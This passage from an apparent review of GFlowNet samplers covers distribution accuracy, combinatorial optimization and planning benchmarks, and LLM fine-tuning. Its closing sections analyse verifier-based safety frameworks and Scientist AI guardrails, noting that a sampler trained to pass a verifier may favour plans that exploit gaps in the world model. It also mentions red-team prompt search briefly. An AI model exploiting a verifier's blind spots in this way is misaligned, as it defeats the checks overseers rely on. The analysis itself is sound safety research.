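These figures are less impressive than the task's description suggests. In the settings that Younis and colleagues list, a genotype has 20 positions with two options each, which gives only about a million genotypes, and the budget allows 250 trajectories for each. A policy that chose evenly among all allowed steps would visit each optimum nearly 70 times on average. The space was therefore small enough to search, and the trained networks missed most of the optima because training had shifted their sampling elsewhere. Missing some of them may be correct, since the reward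 subtracts a penalty that varies among the optima, and an exact sampler would rarely draw those with large penalties.

### Finding a mode and sampling it correctly

Many of these results are mode counts, which are weak evidence of how often the final sampler produces each mode. If a sampler on the chain draws the first 99 states in the right relative proportions but reaches the far end only once in 1,000 draws, it will almost certainly find that end within 10,000 draws, yet its TV will still be about 0.34.

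When a trained sampler misses high-reward regions, the error matters less to a chemist than to someone estimating a Bayesian posterior. The chemist can keep every good molecule that training produces, even if the final sampler would never produce it again.

Younis and colleagues checked the proportions in one case, with four networks and 1,024 equally good modes on a smaller grid. Each network concentrated on a different subset of the modes, and none was close to the target alone. Weighted by their learned Z values, the networks together covered the modes almost evenly, and the KL divergence fell to 0.00015, at least 50 times lower than for any single network. A million draws per network gives only about seven expected visits to each mode, so counting noise alone would produce a divergence of roughly this size. The check is good evidence that the mixture works with four well-trained networks.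 It doesn't cover the differences among the other objects, which received 99.3% of the probability, and it provides little evidence about 64 networks with 4,000 updates each.

The exploration methods usually leave the final proportions to the main sampler. On their grids, Malek and colleagues saw the error drop steeply while the second network exposed missing modes, then fall slowly. They suggest that training in this second phase could continue on the main sampler's own trajectories, because its distribution by then included all the modes. This would also save computation, but it is safe only if no modes are still missing, which is hard to know outside small test problems.

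### Repeated openings and lengths in language models

The chain also resembles a language model that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, where advancing means writing another token and exiting means ending the text. If a short answer earns a high reward early in training, the model learns to stop early and generates fewer long answers, so it gets little training on them. The model then has a length bias, producing certain lengths more often than their rewards justify. If the high-reward answers found early are long, the bias can favor long answers instead.

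A similar loop can cause prefix collapse, where nearly all samples start the same way and differ only later. Suppose a model gives one first token a probability of 99% when the correct probability is 50%. In a batch of 64 samples, there is about a 53% chance that every text starts with that token, so more than half the updates contain no evidence about any other opening. Counting distinct texts would not reveal the problem, because the continuations can still vary widely.

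Trajectory balance also gives noisy updates to any steps that trajectories share, including their opening steps. Subtrajectory balance reduces the noise, but its flow estimates are unreliable for openings that rarely appear in training.

Parallel generation doesn't solve this on its own. Younis and colleagues discuss a system that speeds up trajectory-balance training of language models by collecting samples on many machines. All the machines run recent copies of the same model, so they tend to miss the same openings. Networks that specialize in different regions, or an explorer that targets under-allocated texts, would address the cause more directly. However, the developers of the five exploration methods above tested them on grids, graphs, sets and short sequences, not on language models.

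## How well do they sample near-optimal solutions to hard combinatorial problems?

Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best object in a finite set that is too large to check exhaustively, such as the fastest schedule for a set of jobs. Many of these problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. A trained GFlowNet could quickly offer several good solutions to choose from. But to be useful here, it needs a target distribution that puts almost all the probability on a tiny share of the objects, and such targets are hard to learn.

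### From a cost to a reward

If E(x) is the cost of a solution x, the usual reward is

$$R(x)=e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

β is the inverse temperature, 1/T, so a low temperature means a large β. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2023) note in *Let the Flows Tell* that a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples all solutions equally often as β approaches zero, and only the optimal solutions, again equally often, as β approaches infinity.

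They also restrict the allowed steps so that the network can't produce an invalid solution. One of their problems is to find a graph's maximum independent set, the largest set of vertices with no two joined by an edge. The cost is minus the size of the set. Every vertex starts as undecided. Each step adds an undecided vertex to the set and rules out its neighbours, until no vertex is undecided.

When five vertices, numbered 1 to 5, are connected in a row, the steps can produce only four sets: {1,3,5}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {2,5}. If β is log 3, about 1.1, each additional vertex triples the reward. The reward is 27 for {1,3,5} and 9 for each of the others, so Z = 54 and an exact sampler draws the best set half the time.

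If the backward policy removes each chosen vertex with equal probability, the flows after the first step are 13.5 through each of vertices 1 and 5, and 9 through each of the others. The sampler therefore starts with vertex 1 a quarter of the time. That choice rules out vertex 2, so the sampler next adds 3, 4 or 5, each with probability 1/3. Adding 4 ends the construction, while adding 3 or 5 leaves one more vertex to add. The sampler reaches the best set with probability 1/6 through each of its three possible first vertices, for a total of 1/2.

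| β | Probability of {1,3,5} | Probability of each smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 71% | 10% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.005% |

An untrained policy that picks uniformly at random among the undecided vertices already draws the best set, {1,3,5}, 47% of the time, because that set can be built in six orders and each of the others in only two.

As on the grid in the first section, β has to be large enough to offset the greater number of mediocre solutions. If there are a thousand times as many sets with 19 vertices as with 20, the sampler draws the larger sets more often only when β exceeds log 1,000, about 6.9.

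Zhang, Dai and colleagues use similar rules for three other problems. When building a clique, a set in which every two vertices are connected, they exclude any vertex not connected to all those already chosen. For a dominating set, in which every vertex of the graph is either in the set or next to it, they start with all the vertices and remove them one at a time. The goal in maximum cut is to divide the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. For this problem they exclude any vertex whose addition would reduce the cut, so every finished solution is a local optimum even before the network is trained.

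### Graph problems compared with classical solvers

Zhang, Dai and colleagues trained one network per dataset on thousands of graphs and tested each on 500 others. The "small" graphs had 200 to 300 vertices and the "large" ones 800 to 1,200. The SATLIB graphs, which are derived from logic problems, had up to 1,347. For each test graph, they drew 20 solutions from the network and kept the best.

They compared it with KaMIS, a specialized solver for independent sets, and with Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver. The table shows the stronger of the two for each problem. The times cover the whole test set and exclude training.

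| Problem | Solver's average | GFlowNet's average | Gap | Solver's time | GFlowNet's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, small | 20.10 | 19.18 | 4.6% | 84 min | 0.5 min |
| Independent set, large | 43.15 | 37.48 | 13.1% | 124 min | 4.4 min |
| Independent set, SATLIB | 426 | 423.5 | 0.6% | 256 min | 23 min |
| Clique, small | 19.05 | 16.24 | 14.8% | 1.9 min | 0.7 min |
| Clique, large | 33.89 | 31.42 | 7.3% | 17 min | 4.8 min |
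| Dominating set, small (lower is better) | 27.89 | 28.61 | 2.5% | 1.8 min | 2.3 min |
| Dominating set, large (lower is better) | 103.8 | 110.3 | 5.9% | 14 min | 32 min |
| Maximum cut, small | 732 | 704 | 3.9% | 13 min | 3.0 min |
| Maximum cut, large | 2,915 | 2,865 | 1.7% | 65 min | 21 min |

The solver found better solutions than the GFlowNet in every comparison. The GFlowNet's advantage is speed, especially on small independent set problems, where it took about 0.06 seconds per graph and KaMIS took 10. On dominating sets, though, Gurobi was also faster. Zhang, Dai and colleagues don't report what the solvers would have found in the same time, so we can't tell which method is better when time is short.

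The GFlowNet did better than most other learned methods in these tests. On large independent sets, the reinforcement learning method PPO fell 25% short of KaMIS. The exception was large maximum cuts, where an earlier neural method found slightly better solutions in about an eighth of the time.

The results were similar on another type of random graph. With 700 to 800 vertices, the GFlowNet's sets averaged 41.14 vertices, compared with 44.98 for KaMIS. Earlier papers on comparable graphs reported 41.12 for DIFUSCO, a diffusion model that learns from a solver's solutions, and 42.06 for DIMES, which learns without them. The training and test data differed between these studies, so the small differences among the three averages mean little. On graphs with 9,000 to 11,000 vertices, the GFlowNet's sets were 7% smaller than those from KaMIS, but it took about a quarter of the time.

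Zhang, Dai and colleagues also turned off two steps in the rival methods that learned from solver solutions. One simplifies the graph before the search, and the other improves each solution through small local changes. They did this partly because an earlier study had found that even a randomly initialized network reaches near-optimal solutions with these steps. Any method that combines a network with local search has the same problem. If a local search improves delivery routes proposed by a network, we can't tell from the final route lengths how much the network contributed. A fair test would also run the search from random proposals.

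### What the best of twenty draws can hide

Most of these results are for the best of many draws. That measure suits someone who needs one good solution, but it is a poor test of whether the network samples in proportion to reward. On the five-vertex graph, a sampler with β = 0 draws the best set a quarter of the time, so the best of its 20 draws is optimal 99.7% of the time. A sampler with β = 10 and one that always produces {1,3,5} would score almost the same, although the three distributions are very different. Even a sampler that draws an optimal solution only 11% of the time has a 90% chance of finding one in 20 draws.

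The graph experiments give some indirect, unfavourable evidence about the distribution. Zhang, Dai and colleagues set β to 500, so one more vertex multiplies the reward by about 10<sup>217</sup>. A graph with 1,200 vertices has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> sets of up to 43 vertices. An exact sampler would therefore draw a largest independent set almost every time, and a single draw would match or beat KaMIS.

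The GFlowNet's best draw out of 20 was on average 0.9 vertices short of the optimum on the small graphs and 5.7 short on the large ones. If all 20 draws for a graph miss the optimum, we can be 95% confident that the sampler finds an optimal set less than 14% of the time, so its total variation distance from the target is at least 0.86. This bound probably applies to nearly all the large graphs. The network learned to build good sets, but it sampled from a distribution far from the one its reward specified.

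Zhang, Dai and colleagues tried values of β from 1 to 5,000 and got similar results with any value of 100 or more. This has the same explanation. For graphs of this size, the target distribution is almost the same at β = 100 as at 5,000, and the results are limited by how well the network can approximate it.

The training loss is another reason for doubt. Some trajectories had about 400 steps, too many to fit in one graphics processor's memory during training, so the researchers trained on randomly chosen single steps. They also used the forward-looking loss, and da Silva and colleagues showed that this loss can reach zero with the wrong distribution if training omits a constraint at finished objects. We can't tell from the average size of the best sets whether training included that constraint.

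The target at large β gives tied optimal solutions equal probability, which could be useful in optimization. Zhang, Dai and colleagues present diversity as an advantage of GFlowNets over reinforcement learning, but their result tables list only solution sizes and running times. Counting how often the network drew each of several known optimal sets would have tested the claim more directly.

### Schedules for imperfectly modelled hardware

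Variety is more useful when the objective is uncertain. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (Zhang, Rainone and colleagues, 2023) studies how to run the operations of a computer program on four identical devices. Some operations need the results of others, and the aim is to finish as early as possible. Testing a schedule on real hardware takes a long time, so optimizers usually estimate the running time with a proxy. The proxy in this study assumes, for example, that data moves between devices instantly.

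A step assigns one operation to a device, and it is allowed only if all the operations that it depends on are already in the schedule. The score U(x) is the speedup, the running time on a single device divided by the running time of the schedule. The reward is

$$\log R(x)=\frac{U(x)-4}{\sigma}$$

where σ is a temperature. When Zhang, Rainone and colleagues used the speedup itself as the reward, they needed a prohibitive number of samples to find good schedules. At σ = 0.005, which corresponds to β = 200, a schedule with a speedup of 3.1 is about 500 million times as likely as one with a speedup of 3.0.

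The network takes the logarithm of the temperature σ as an input and trains on a range of temperatures, so users can choose how selective it should be without retraining it. On a program with 25 operations, lower temperatures shifted the samples toward better schedules, even at 0.005, which was outside the training range. This shows that lowering the temperature has the intended effect, but not that the network samples schedules in the right proportions.

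A network that handles many programs also has a different Z for each one, and Z is hard to predict. Zhang, Rainone and colleagues avoid this by using the trajectory weights w(τ) from earlier sections. These all equal Z for an exact sampler, so training can minimize the variance of log w(τ) among trajectories for the same program, without an estimate of Z:

$$L_V(\tau)=\bigl(\log w(\tau)-\text{average of }\log w\bigr)^2$$

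In the experiments, the GFlowNet drew 1,000 schedules and the researchers kept the 100 with the best proxy scores. They then evaluated these on three simulated targets that differed from the proxy. In one, the running times of the operations were wrong, and in the others, slow connections or delays held up the movement of data. The baselines were list scheduling, which is a standard rule that produces a single schedule, a genetic algorithm and PPO. These are the speedups for one program:

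| Method | Proxy | Wrong running times | Slow connections | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

The GFlowNet had the lowest proxy score and the best result on two of the three targets. Its schedules were the most varied, so they were less likely to share a hidden flaw. Its results barely changed between runs, while the speedups for PPO and the genetic algorithm had standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.45 when connections were slow.

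The comparison with list scheduling is less informative, because only one of its schedules was tried on the target, while the other methods could try up to 100. On programs from commercial products that the network hadn't seen in training, the GFlowNet was best on all three targets, though PPO did not converge there. The targets were simulations, not physical devices.

The results support sampling as protection against an inaccurate proxy, but they don't test proportional sampling, because the researchers kept only the top tenth of the draws. Variety alone isn't enough. Zhang, Rainone and colleagues point out that PPO's schedules on the commercial programs were more varied than the genetic algorithm's but ran more slowly, because their average quality was low.

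### Where researchers measure the distribution

Studies of GFlowNets generally measure distance from the target distribution on problems small enough to enumerate, and use other scores on hard ones. For example, *Avoid What You Know* reports total variation distance on grids and random walks, but scores the quadratic knapsack by the average reward of the best 200 distinct solutions found during training. In this NP-hard problem, one fills a bag with items that may be worth more or less in combination. The paper used 128 or 256 kinds of item and a weight limit of 60, and compared its method with other GFlowNet training methods. The comparison shows which method finds good solutions sooner, but not how far those solutions are from the optimum.

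The knapsack reward was the bag's value, not an exponential of it, so an exact sampler would draw a bag only 10% more often if it were worth 10% more. A network that favoured valuable bags much more strongly would sample less accurately but probably score better.

Physicists have done more of this checking on hard problems, because they want the correct averages at each temperature as well as the lowest-energy state.

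### Learned samplers on hard colouring problems

*Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* (Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues, 2022) used autoregressive networks to propose complete new configurations to a Markov chain, which corrects for the networks' errors by rejecting some proposals. These global moves can jump to any region the network has learned, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo changes one variable at a time.

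They first confirmed that the method works on an easy problem, a 10 × 10 spin glass. This is a grid of spins that each point up or down, with random couplings that make neighbouring spins prefer to agree or disagree. At β = 1.5, the chain with global moves produced an independent configuration in about a millisecond, compared with 0.12 seconds for single-spin moves. It accepted nearly every proposal at all temperatures. The network's entropy also matched the correct value, so it had not lost any large part of the distribution.

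The hard problem was to colour the nodes of a random graph with ten colours so that connected nodes differ. The graph had 250 nodes with 40 neighbours each on average, or about 5,000 edges. Each colouring was scored by its number of conflicts, which are edges with the same colour at both ends. A random colouring has about 500 conflicts. Below a temperature of about 0.18, the time local moves need grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

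Testing a sampler at such temperatures requires correct samples from the distribution that is too hard to sample. Ciarella and colleagues got them by first choosing a random colouring, then building a random graph for which it was a typical colouring at the chosen temperature. In this problem, theory guarantees that the resulting graphs have the same statistics as ordinary random graphs.

They tried two ways of training the network:

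- **Training on correct samples** minimizes forward KL. The network's colourings had too high a cost once the temperature fell below about 1, and the acceptance rate dropped exponentially as β rose. The method failed at a temperature of 0.5, far above the point at which local moves become exponentially slow. It used up to 100,000 correct samples, which a user facing a really hard problem wouldn't have.
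- **Training on the network's own draws** minimizes reverse KL. The average cost stayed accurate down to a temperature of 0.3, but the entropy fell well below the correct value, a sign of mode collapse. The chain kept accepting moves, yet it never left the small region that the network had learned.

The high acceptance rate in the second case is as misleading as the faulty sampler's perfect effective sample size in an earlier section. The first case is a different failure. The network already has correct samples from the whole distribution, so better exploration wouldn't help. Larger networks, including graph neural networks, tended to overfit, and a single-layer network gave the best results.

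These networks were not GFlowNets, but a GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance on its own samples would probably collapse too, because that loss has the same average gradient as reverse KL. Ciarella and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures might do better.

The acceptance rate, like the effective sample size, falls quickly as small errors add up over more variables. If the KL divergence is 0.05 per node and the log weights are normally distributed, the chain accepts about one proposal in 2,500 with 250 nodes and about one in 650 billion with 1,000 nodes. A learned sampler therefore has to become more accurate per variable to remain useful as problems grow.

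*Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (Ghio, Dandi and colleagues, 2023) analyses mathematically how well these three kinds of method can sample from spin-glass models, using the tools physicists use to map the phases of such systems. It finds that all three can run into an abrupt phase transition partway through generating a sample. Because of this, they fail in some cases where ordinary Monte Carlo works, but they succeed in others where Monte Carlo is slow, so combining the two approaches might help.

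### A later success that combines global and local moves

Francesco Zamponi, one of Ciarella's co-authors, later helped show that combining machine learning with Monte Carlo can work. In *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi searched for the lowest-energy states of three-dimensional spin glasses, an NP-hard problem. They wrote that there was then no evidence that any machine-learning-assisted sampler was effective on challenging optimization problems. The methods they surveyed included diffusion models and autoregressive networks, and they noted that other researchers had contested earlier claims of superiority.

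Global annealing starts with many configurations at a high temperature, where sampling is easy. It trains a network on these, lowers the temperature slightly and uses the network to propose global moves. Between global moves, it makes 15 sweeps of single-spin changes. It then retrains the network on the updated configurations and repeats these steps until the temperature is low.

Without the local moves, the method almost never found the lowest energy on a hard instance with 1,000 spins. Results also got much worse when the rule for accepting or rejecting global moves left out its correction for the network's own probabilities. A GFlowNet that can build the same object in many orders would have to make this correction with the weights of whole trajectories.

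Del Bono and colleagues compared the method with two classical algorithms, measuring running time with similar code for all three. Simulated annealing makes only local moves while the temperature falls. Population annealing does the same with many configurations and, at each temperature, copies the promising ones and drops others. The results depended on the size and difficulty of the problem:

- With 1,000 spins, global annealing beat simulated annealing. Population annealing was faster on most of 200 instances but did much worse on some of the hardest.
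- With 2,744 spins, global annealing consistently beat population annealing, with the same settings as before.

This is stronger evidence than the graph results, because the comparison gives every method the same running time and shows an advantage that grows with problem size. However, the comparison covers only one family of problems, and for the largest instances the researchers had to estimate the lowest energy from longer runs. The score was the share of runs that reached this energy, so it measures search rather than sampling. The network is also retrained for every instance, whereas the GFlowNets for graphs and schedules are trained once and then applied to new problems.

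## What changes when the sampled object is a plan?

A molecule is the same object every time the network builds it, but the same plan can turn out well one day and badly the next. To sample plans in proportion to reward, we therefore have to decide whether the sampler should draw a fixed sequence of actions, a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation), or an outcome.

Suppose a driver must cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. Every day a traffic jam blocks one of them, each equally often, and the radio announces which one before the driver has to choose. Taking the clear route earns a reward of 3, and taking the jammed one earns 1.

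| What the sampler draws | Options and their average rewards | Probability of taking the clear route | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed choice, made before leaving | Bridge 2, tunnel 2 | 50% | 2 |
| A policy, chosen before leaving | Always bridge 2, always tunnel 2, follow the radio 3, do the opposite 1 | 62.5% | 2.25 |
| An outcome, chosen after the announcement | Clear route 3, jammed route 1 | 75% | 2.5 |

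All three samplers are exact and use the same rewards, but they lead to different driving. There are also far more policies than fixed choices. With 20 possible announcements, there would be about a million policies but still only two fixed choices.

Fixed sequences of actions are the easiest plans for a GFlowNet to sample. Adding an action to the list is deterministic even if carrying it out is not, so the earlier guarantees apply as long as each list has a definite reward. The schedules in the previous section were fixed sequences.

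### Outcomes that no policy can produce

Suppose the only available action leads to A or B with equal probability, and their rewards are 3 and 1. Sampling in proportion to reward would reach A 75% of the time, but every policy reaches it 50% of the time, so the total variation distance from the target distribution is 0.25 whatever the training method.

If a second action led to A with probability 90%, the agent could take it 62.5% of the time and the fair coin otherwise, to reach A 75% of the time. In general, an agent can reach only mixtures of the outcome distributions that its policies produce, and the target may not be one of these mixtures.

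Standard GFlowNet training can also fail to reach an achievable target distribution. *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two outcomes whose ideal probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, but standard training produces 5/12 and 7/12.

### Three repairs

**Stochastic GFlowNets** split each move into the agent's choice of an action a in state s and the environment's random response, which leads to the next state s′. Detailed balance then becomes

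$$F(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)=F(s')\,P_B\bigl((s,a)\mid s'\bigr)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and P is the probability of the environment's response, which training cannot change. If P is unknown, a second network learns it from observed transitions. A sampler that satisfies the equation everywhere draws outcomes in proportion to reward.

In the fair-coin example, no sampler can satisfy the balance equations for both outcomes, because A requires a flow of 6 through the action and B requires a flow of 2. Training settles at about 3.5, where the squared log-ratio is 0.30 for both outcomes. Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games*, point out that when the equations conflict, the best solution also depends on which trajectories training uses. Independence from that choice is normally one of the main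 advantages of balance losses.

Pan and colleagues tested their method on grids where the environment replaced the chosen move with a random one a quarter of the time. It came closer to the target distribution than ordinary GFlowNets, PPO or a Markov chain. They also used it to generate antimicrobial peptides with 10% random moves. Its best 100 sequences had an average reward of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary GFlowNet, and it found 19.5 modes on average, compared with 3.

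In **expected flow networks**, the agent picks each action in proportion to the flow that follows it, and outcomes are no longer required to appear in proportion to reward. At a state where the agent chooses, the flow is the sum of the flows after each action, as usual. At a state where the environment responds, the flow is the average of the flows after each possible response, weighted by the environment's probabilities.

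Jiralerspong and colleagues prove that these equations have exactly one solution, so a flexible enough network can reach zero loss everywhere, and any training distribution that covers all trajectories leads to the same policy. That policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the total reward the agent could reach after it, averaged over the ways the environment might behave. They prove this for trees, where every history is a separate state. An outcome that can be reached by two routes is therefore counted twice, which is the path-count bias from the comparison with reinforcement learning.

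Summing over the agent's future options can also make it pass up a win for a position that offers many draws. Suppose one move in a game wins at once, with a reward of 7.4, and another leads to a position with ten possible moves that each end in a draw, with a reward of 1. The flows are 7.4 and 10, so the agent passes up the win 57% of the time. Jiralerspong and colleagues saw such behaviour in complex games and corrected it by dividing each reward by the number of options the player had at each turn. In this example, the correction makes the agent take the win 88% of the time.

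Pairs of these networks were then trained to play each other. In tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to solve exactly, the learned flows converged to the correct values. The agent stopped losing to a random opponent within 5,000 training steps, but its flows kept getting more accurate for another 20,000, so good play is weak evidence of accurate probabilities. In Connect-4, the agent chose the best move in over 80% of positions after three hours of training and beat an open-source version of AlphaZero in nearly every game, though that opponent used only 25 search iterations per move. The trained agent always played its most probable move in these tournaments, so the results show how well it plays as a maximizer.

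**Quantile flows** are designed for cases where the same finished object can earn different rewards. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* that an ordinary GFlowNet trained on noisy rewards draws objects in proportion to exp(E[log R]), the geometric mean of the reward. This happens because the balance loss is a squared difference of logarithms, which is smallest on average when the network matches the mean log reward. An object that earns 1 or 3 with equal probability is therefore drawn as if its reward were about 1.73, rather than the mean of 2.

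The network learns the quantiles of a distribution for the flow on each arrow. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the flow falls below 10% of the time. These quantiles describe uncertainty about a flow, not the top-scoring fraction of actions that a quantilizer samples from.

A cautious user can make the policy follow the average of the lowest 10% of flow values. Zhang and colleagues tested this on grids with risky regions, where the reward was occasionally very low. The cautious policy entered these regions least often and still found all the safe modes. However, the method sets no limit on the probability of a risky choice, and it overstates the risk behind a state with several independent gambles because it adds up flows as if they all rose and fell together.

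We can compare the methods on a choice between the coin toss (3 or 1) and a sure reward of 2. Both average 2.

| Method | Probability of choosing the coin toss, β = 1 | Probability, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic GFlowNet (best fit) | 63% | 53% |
| Expected flow network | 50% | 72% |
| Ordinary GFlowNet trained on the noisy reward | 46% | 36% |
| Quantile flows, average of the worse half | 33% | 6% |

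The reward exponent makes the expected flow network favour risky actions, because it averages the rewards after raising them to the fourth power. The coin toss is then worth (81 + 1)/2 = 41 and the sure option 16. In terms of a utility U with R = exp(βU), the network weights an action by E[exp(βU)], so a gain in utility raises the weight more than an equal loss lowers it. The ordinary GFlowNet weights the action by exp(βE[U]), which depends only on average utility. Zhang and colleagues present the ordinary GFlowNet's behaviour as a limitation, but someone who wants a planner to favour actions with high average utility might prefer it.

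### Language models that sample plans

The largest experiments with plans use language models on puzzles and mathematics, where each action has a definite result and the difficulties above do not arise. *Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats each reasoning step as one action. In BlocksWorld, for example, the model has to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks, and one step might be picking up the blue block. The model proposes the steps, and training minimizes the variance of the trajectory weights, as in the scheduling experiments.

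Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on 15 examples. At test time, the model got 40 attempts at each six-step problem, which counted as solved if any attempt worked.

| Method | Six-step problems solved | Different correct plans per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of Reasoning | 78.4% | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning on example solutions | 34.7% | 1.04 |
| The same, followed by PPO | 24.6% | 1.08 |
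| The same, followed by a GFlowNet over single tokens | 40.7% | 1.05 |
| RAP, a tree search guided by the untuned model | 69.7% | not reported |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 93.9% | 1.05 |

The trained model found more varied plans than the others, but on most problems it found only one. Without knowing how many valid plans each problem has, we can't tell whether it missed any.

Much of the gain came from search during training. Yu and colleagues took the best plan in each batch and replaced its later part with random moves. Without this search, the model solved 53.9% of the problems. When they also removed the rewards for intermediate steps, it solved 30.3%, fewer than the model trained only on example solutions.

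Those intermediate rewards also change the target distribution. Reaching the goal adds 100 to a plan's reward, and each step adds λ × (−1/log P), where P is the language model's probability for that step. If λ were 1, a single step with a probability of 99% would add 99.5, so a failed plan could have as high a reward as a successful one. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when λ was too large.

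The advantage was smaller on other tasks. The method solved 57.4% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 52.7% for fine-tuning on examples, and 10.9% of problems in a four-step Rubik's Cube task, compared with 1.8%. As in the optimization studies, these scores don't measure whether the method samples in proportion to reward.

### Scaling up, and what happens to the target

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that write long solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The target multiplies the original model's probability of an answer by exp(βr), where r is the reward. On six mathematics benchmarks, they report average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and 5.1% over PPO. They averaged accuracy over 16 attempts per problem, which measures the quality of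 typical samples better than scoring only the best of 40 does.

However, two changes that stabilize training also alter the target. The first divides log-probabilities by the length of the answer, because sums over thousands of tokens made the gradients explode:

$$L=w\left(\log Z+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta\,\hat r(y)\right)^2$$

Here π is the trained model, π<sub>ref</sub> the original one, |y| the number of tokens, w a weight that corrects for slightly outdated samples, and r̂ the normalized reward. If every answer has n tokens, the loss is zero when π(y) is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(y) exp(nβr̂). With the declared β of 15 and answers of 1,000 tokens, nβ is 15,000. A few hundred training steps will move a model toward that solution but not all the way to it.

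The second change rescales rewards within each group of eight answers to the same problem by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If four answers are correct, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is about 2. If only one is correct, the gap is about 3. An answer's reward therefore depends on the other answers in its group, so there is no single fixed target.

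Even without the division by length, a gap of 2 and a β of 15 favour correct answers by a factor of e<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>13</sup>, so an exact sampler would behave almost identically to the original model restricted to correct answers. Zhu and colleagues also tested their models at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, so the reported accuracy is for a sharper distribution than the one they trained.

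Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that the learned partition function, Z, contributed almost nothing. Average accuracy was 35.6% with the learned value and 36.2% when they replaced it with random noise. This fits the earlier proof that, on a sampler's own draws, the estimate of Z doesn't affect the average gradient. The network that estimated Z also appeared to destabilize training, since gradients exploded in 55 of 421 steps of a FlowRL run. Instead of using this network, they average the log trajectory weights over the answers in each group. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2,048 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, 144 points above a FlowRL model of the same size.

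They call the division by length a mild approximation when answers are about equally long. They also state that their proof only describes the target solution and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The benchmark gains could therefore come from more exploration or a better-behaved loss, even if the model doesn't match the declared distribution.

Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, looked at the distribution more directly, on tasks such as writing arithmetic expressions equal to 24. Trajectory balance quickly led to the prefix collapse described earlier. Subtrajectory balance led to length bias, because the model could reduce its loss by changing when it stopped instead of what it wrote. They keep trajectory balance and add a term that gives each opening credit for the rewards found later in the same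 text. This term moves the optimum slightly off the target. They prove that the trajectory balance loss remaining at the new optimum is at most the weight of the added term times that term's value at the exact solution.

*GFlowPO* (2026) surveys other language model applications, including searching for varied prompts that make a model misbehave. In these applications, as in mathematics, a user can check each sample after the model produces it.

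### A verifier that checks each proposal

David Dalrymple and colleagues build a safety framework on such checks in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that has to prove the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, AI developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as developers of critical infrastructure do.

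A GFlowNet could propose varied plans in such a framework, and the verifier would discard any it couldn't prove acceptable. If the verifier checks every plan separately, the safety argument doesn't depend on whether the sampler matches its target. Mode collapse would only slow the search or leave the user without an acceptable plan.

In the driving example, if the driver can change route after hearing the radio, the verifier would have to check a proof about the policy that covers every possible announcement. A proof about "take the bridge" wouldn't be enough, because it covers only a fixed route. When outcomes are random, the specification would also have to limit the probability of harm, because few useful plans could rule it out altogether.

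The proof holds only as far as the world model is accurate. If the model omits a danger, a harmful plan can pass. Sampling varied plans doesn't prevent this, and a sampler trained to produce plans that pass may learn to favour those that pass because of the omission.

### Sampling theories instead of actions

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different use for samplers in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. Among other things, it would help researchers, check actions that other AI systems propose, and help people build more capable AI systems safely.

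GFlowNet-type training could give an AI system its beliefs by teaching it to sample theories from their Bayesian posterior, as in the earlier work on causal graphs. The reward depends only on the prior and the data, so the system can't increase it by influencing what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues list such a fixed training objective among their methods to keep agency from emerging, along with restricting the system to counterfactual questions.

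Safety here depends on accurate sampling, unlike in the verification framework. Suppose two theories fit the evidence. The first has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts that a proposed action causes harm once in 1,000 times. The second has a probability of 10% and predicts harm half the time. The overall probability of harm is 5.1%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% stops the action. If the sampler draws the second theory only 1% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.6%, and the action goes ahead. The sampler's total variation distance from the correct posterior is only 0.09. Samplers in the earlier experiments often had larger errors, even on small grids.

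## Could a learned sampler act as a soft quantilizer?

A verifier needs a world model and a specification, and for many decisions nobody can supply them. People may still trust the plans that careful people ordinarily make, since most of those plans do little harm. A quantilizer needs only this weaker knowledge. It ranks plans by a utility function, as a maximizer does, but then picks at random from the best few per cent of what a trusted source would produce.

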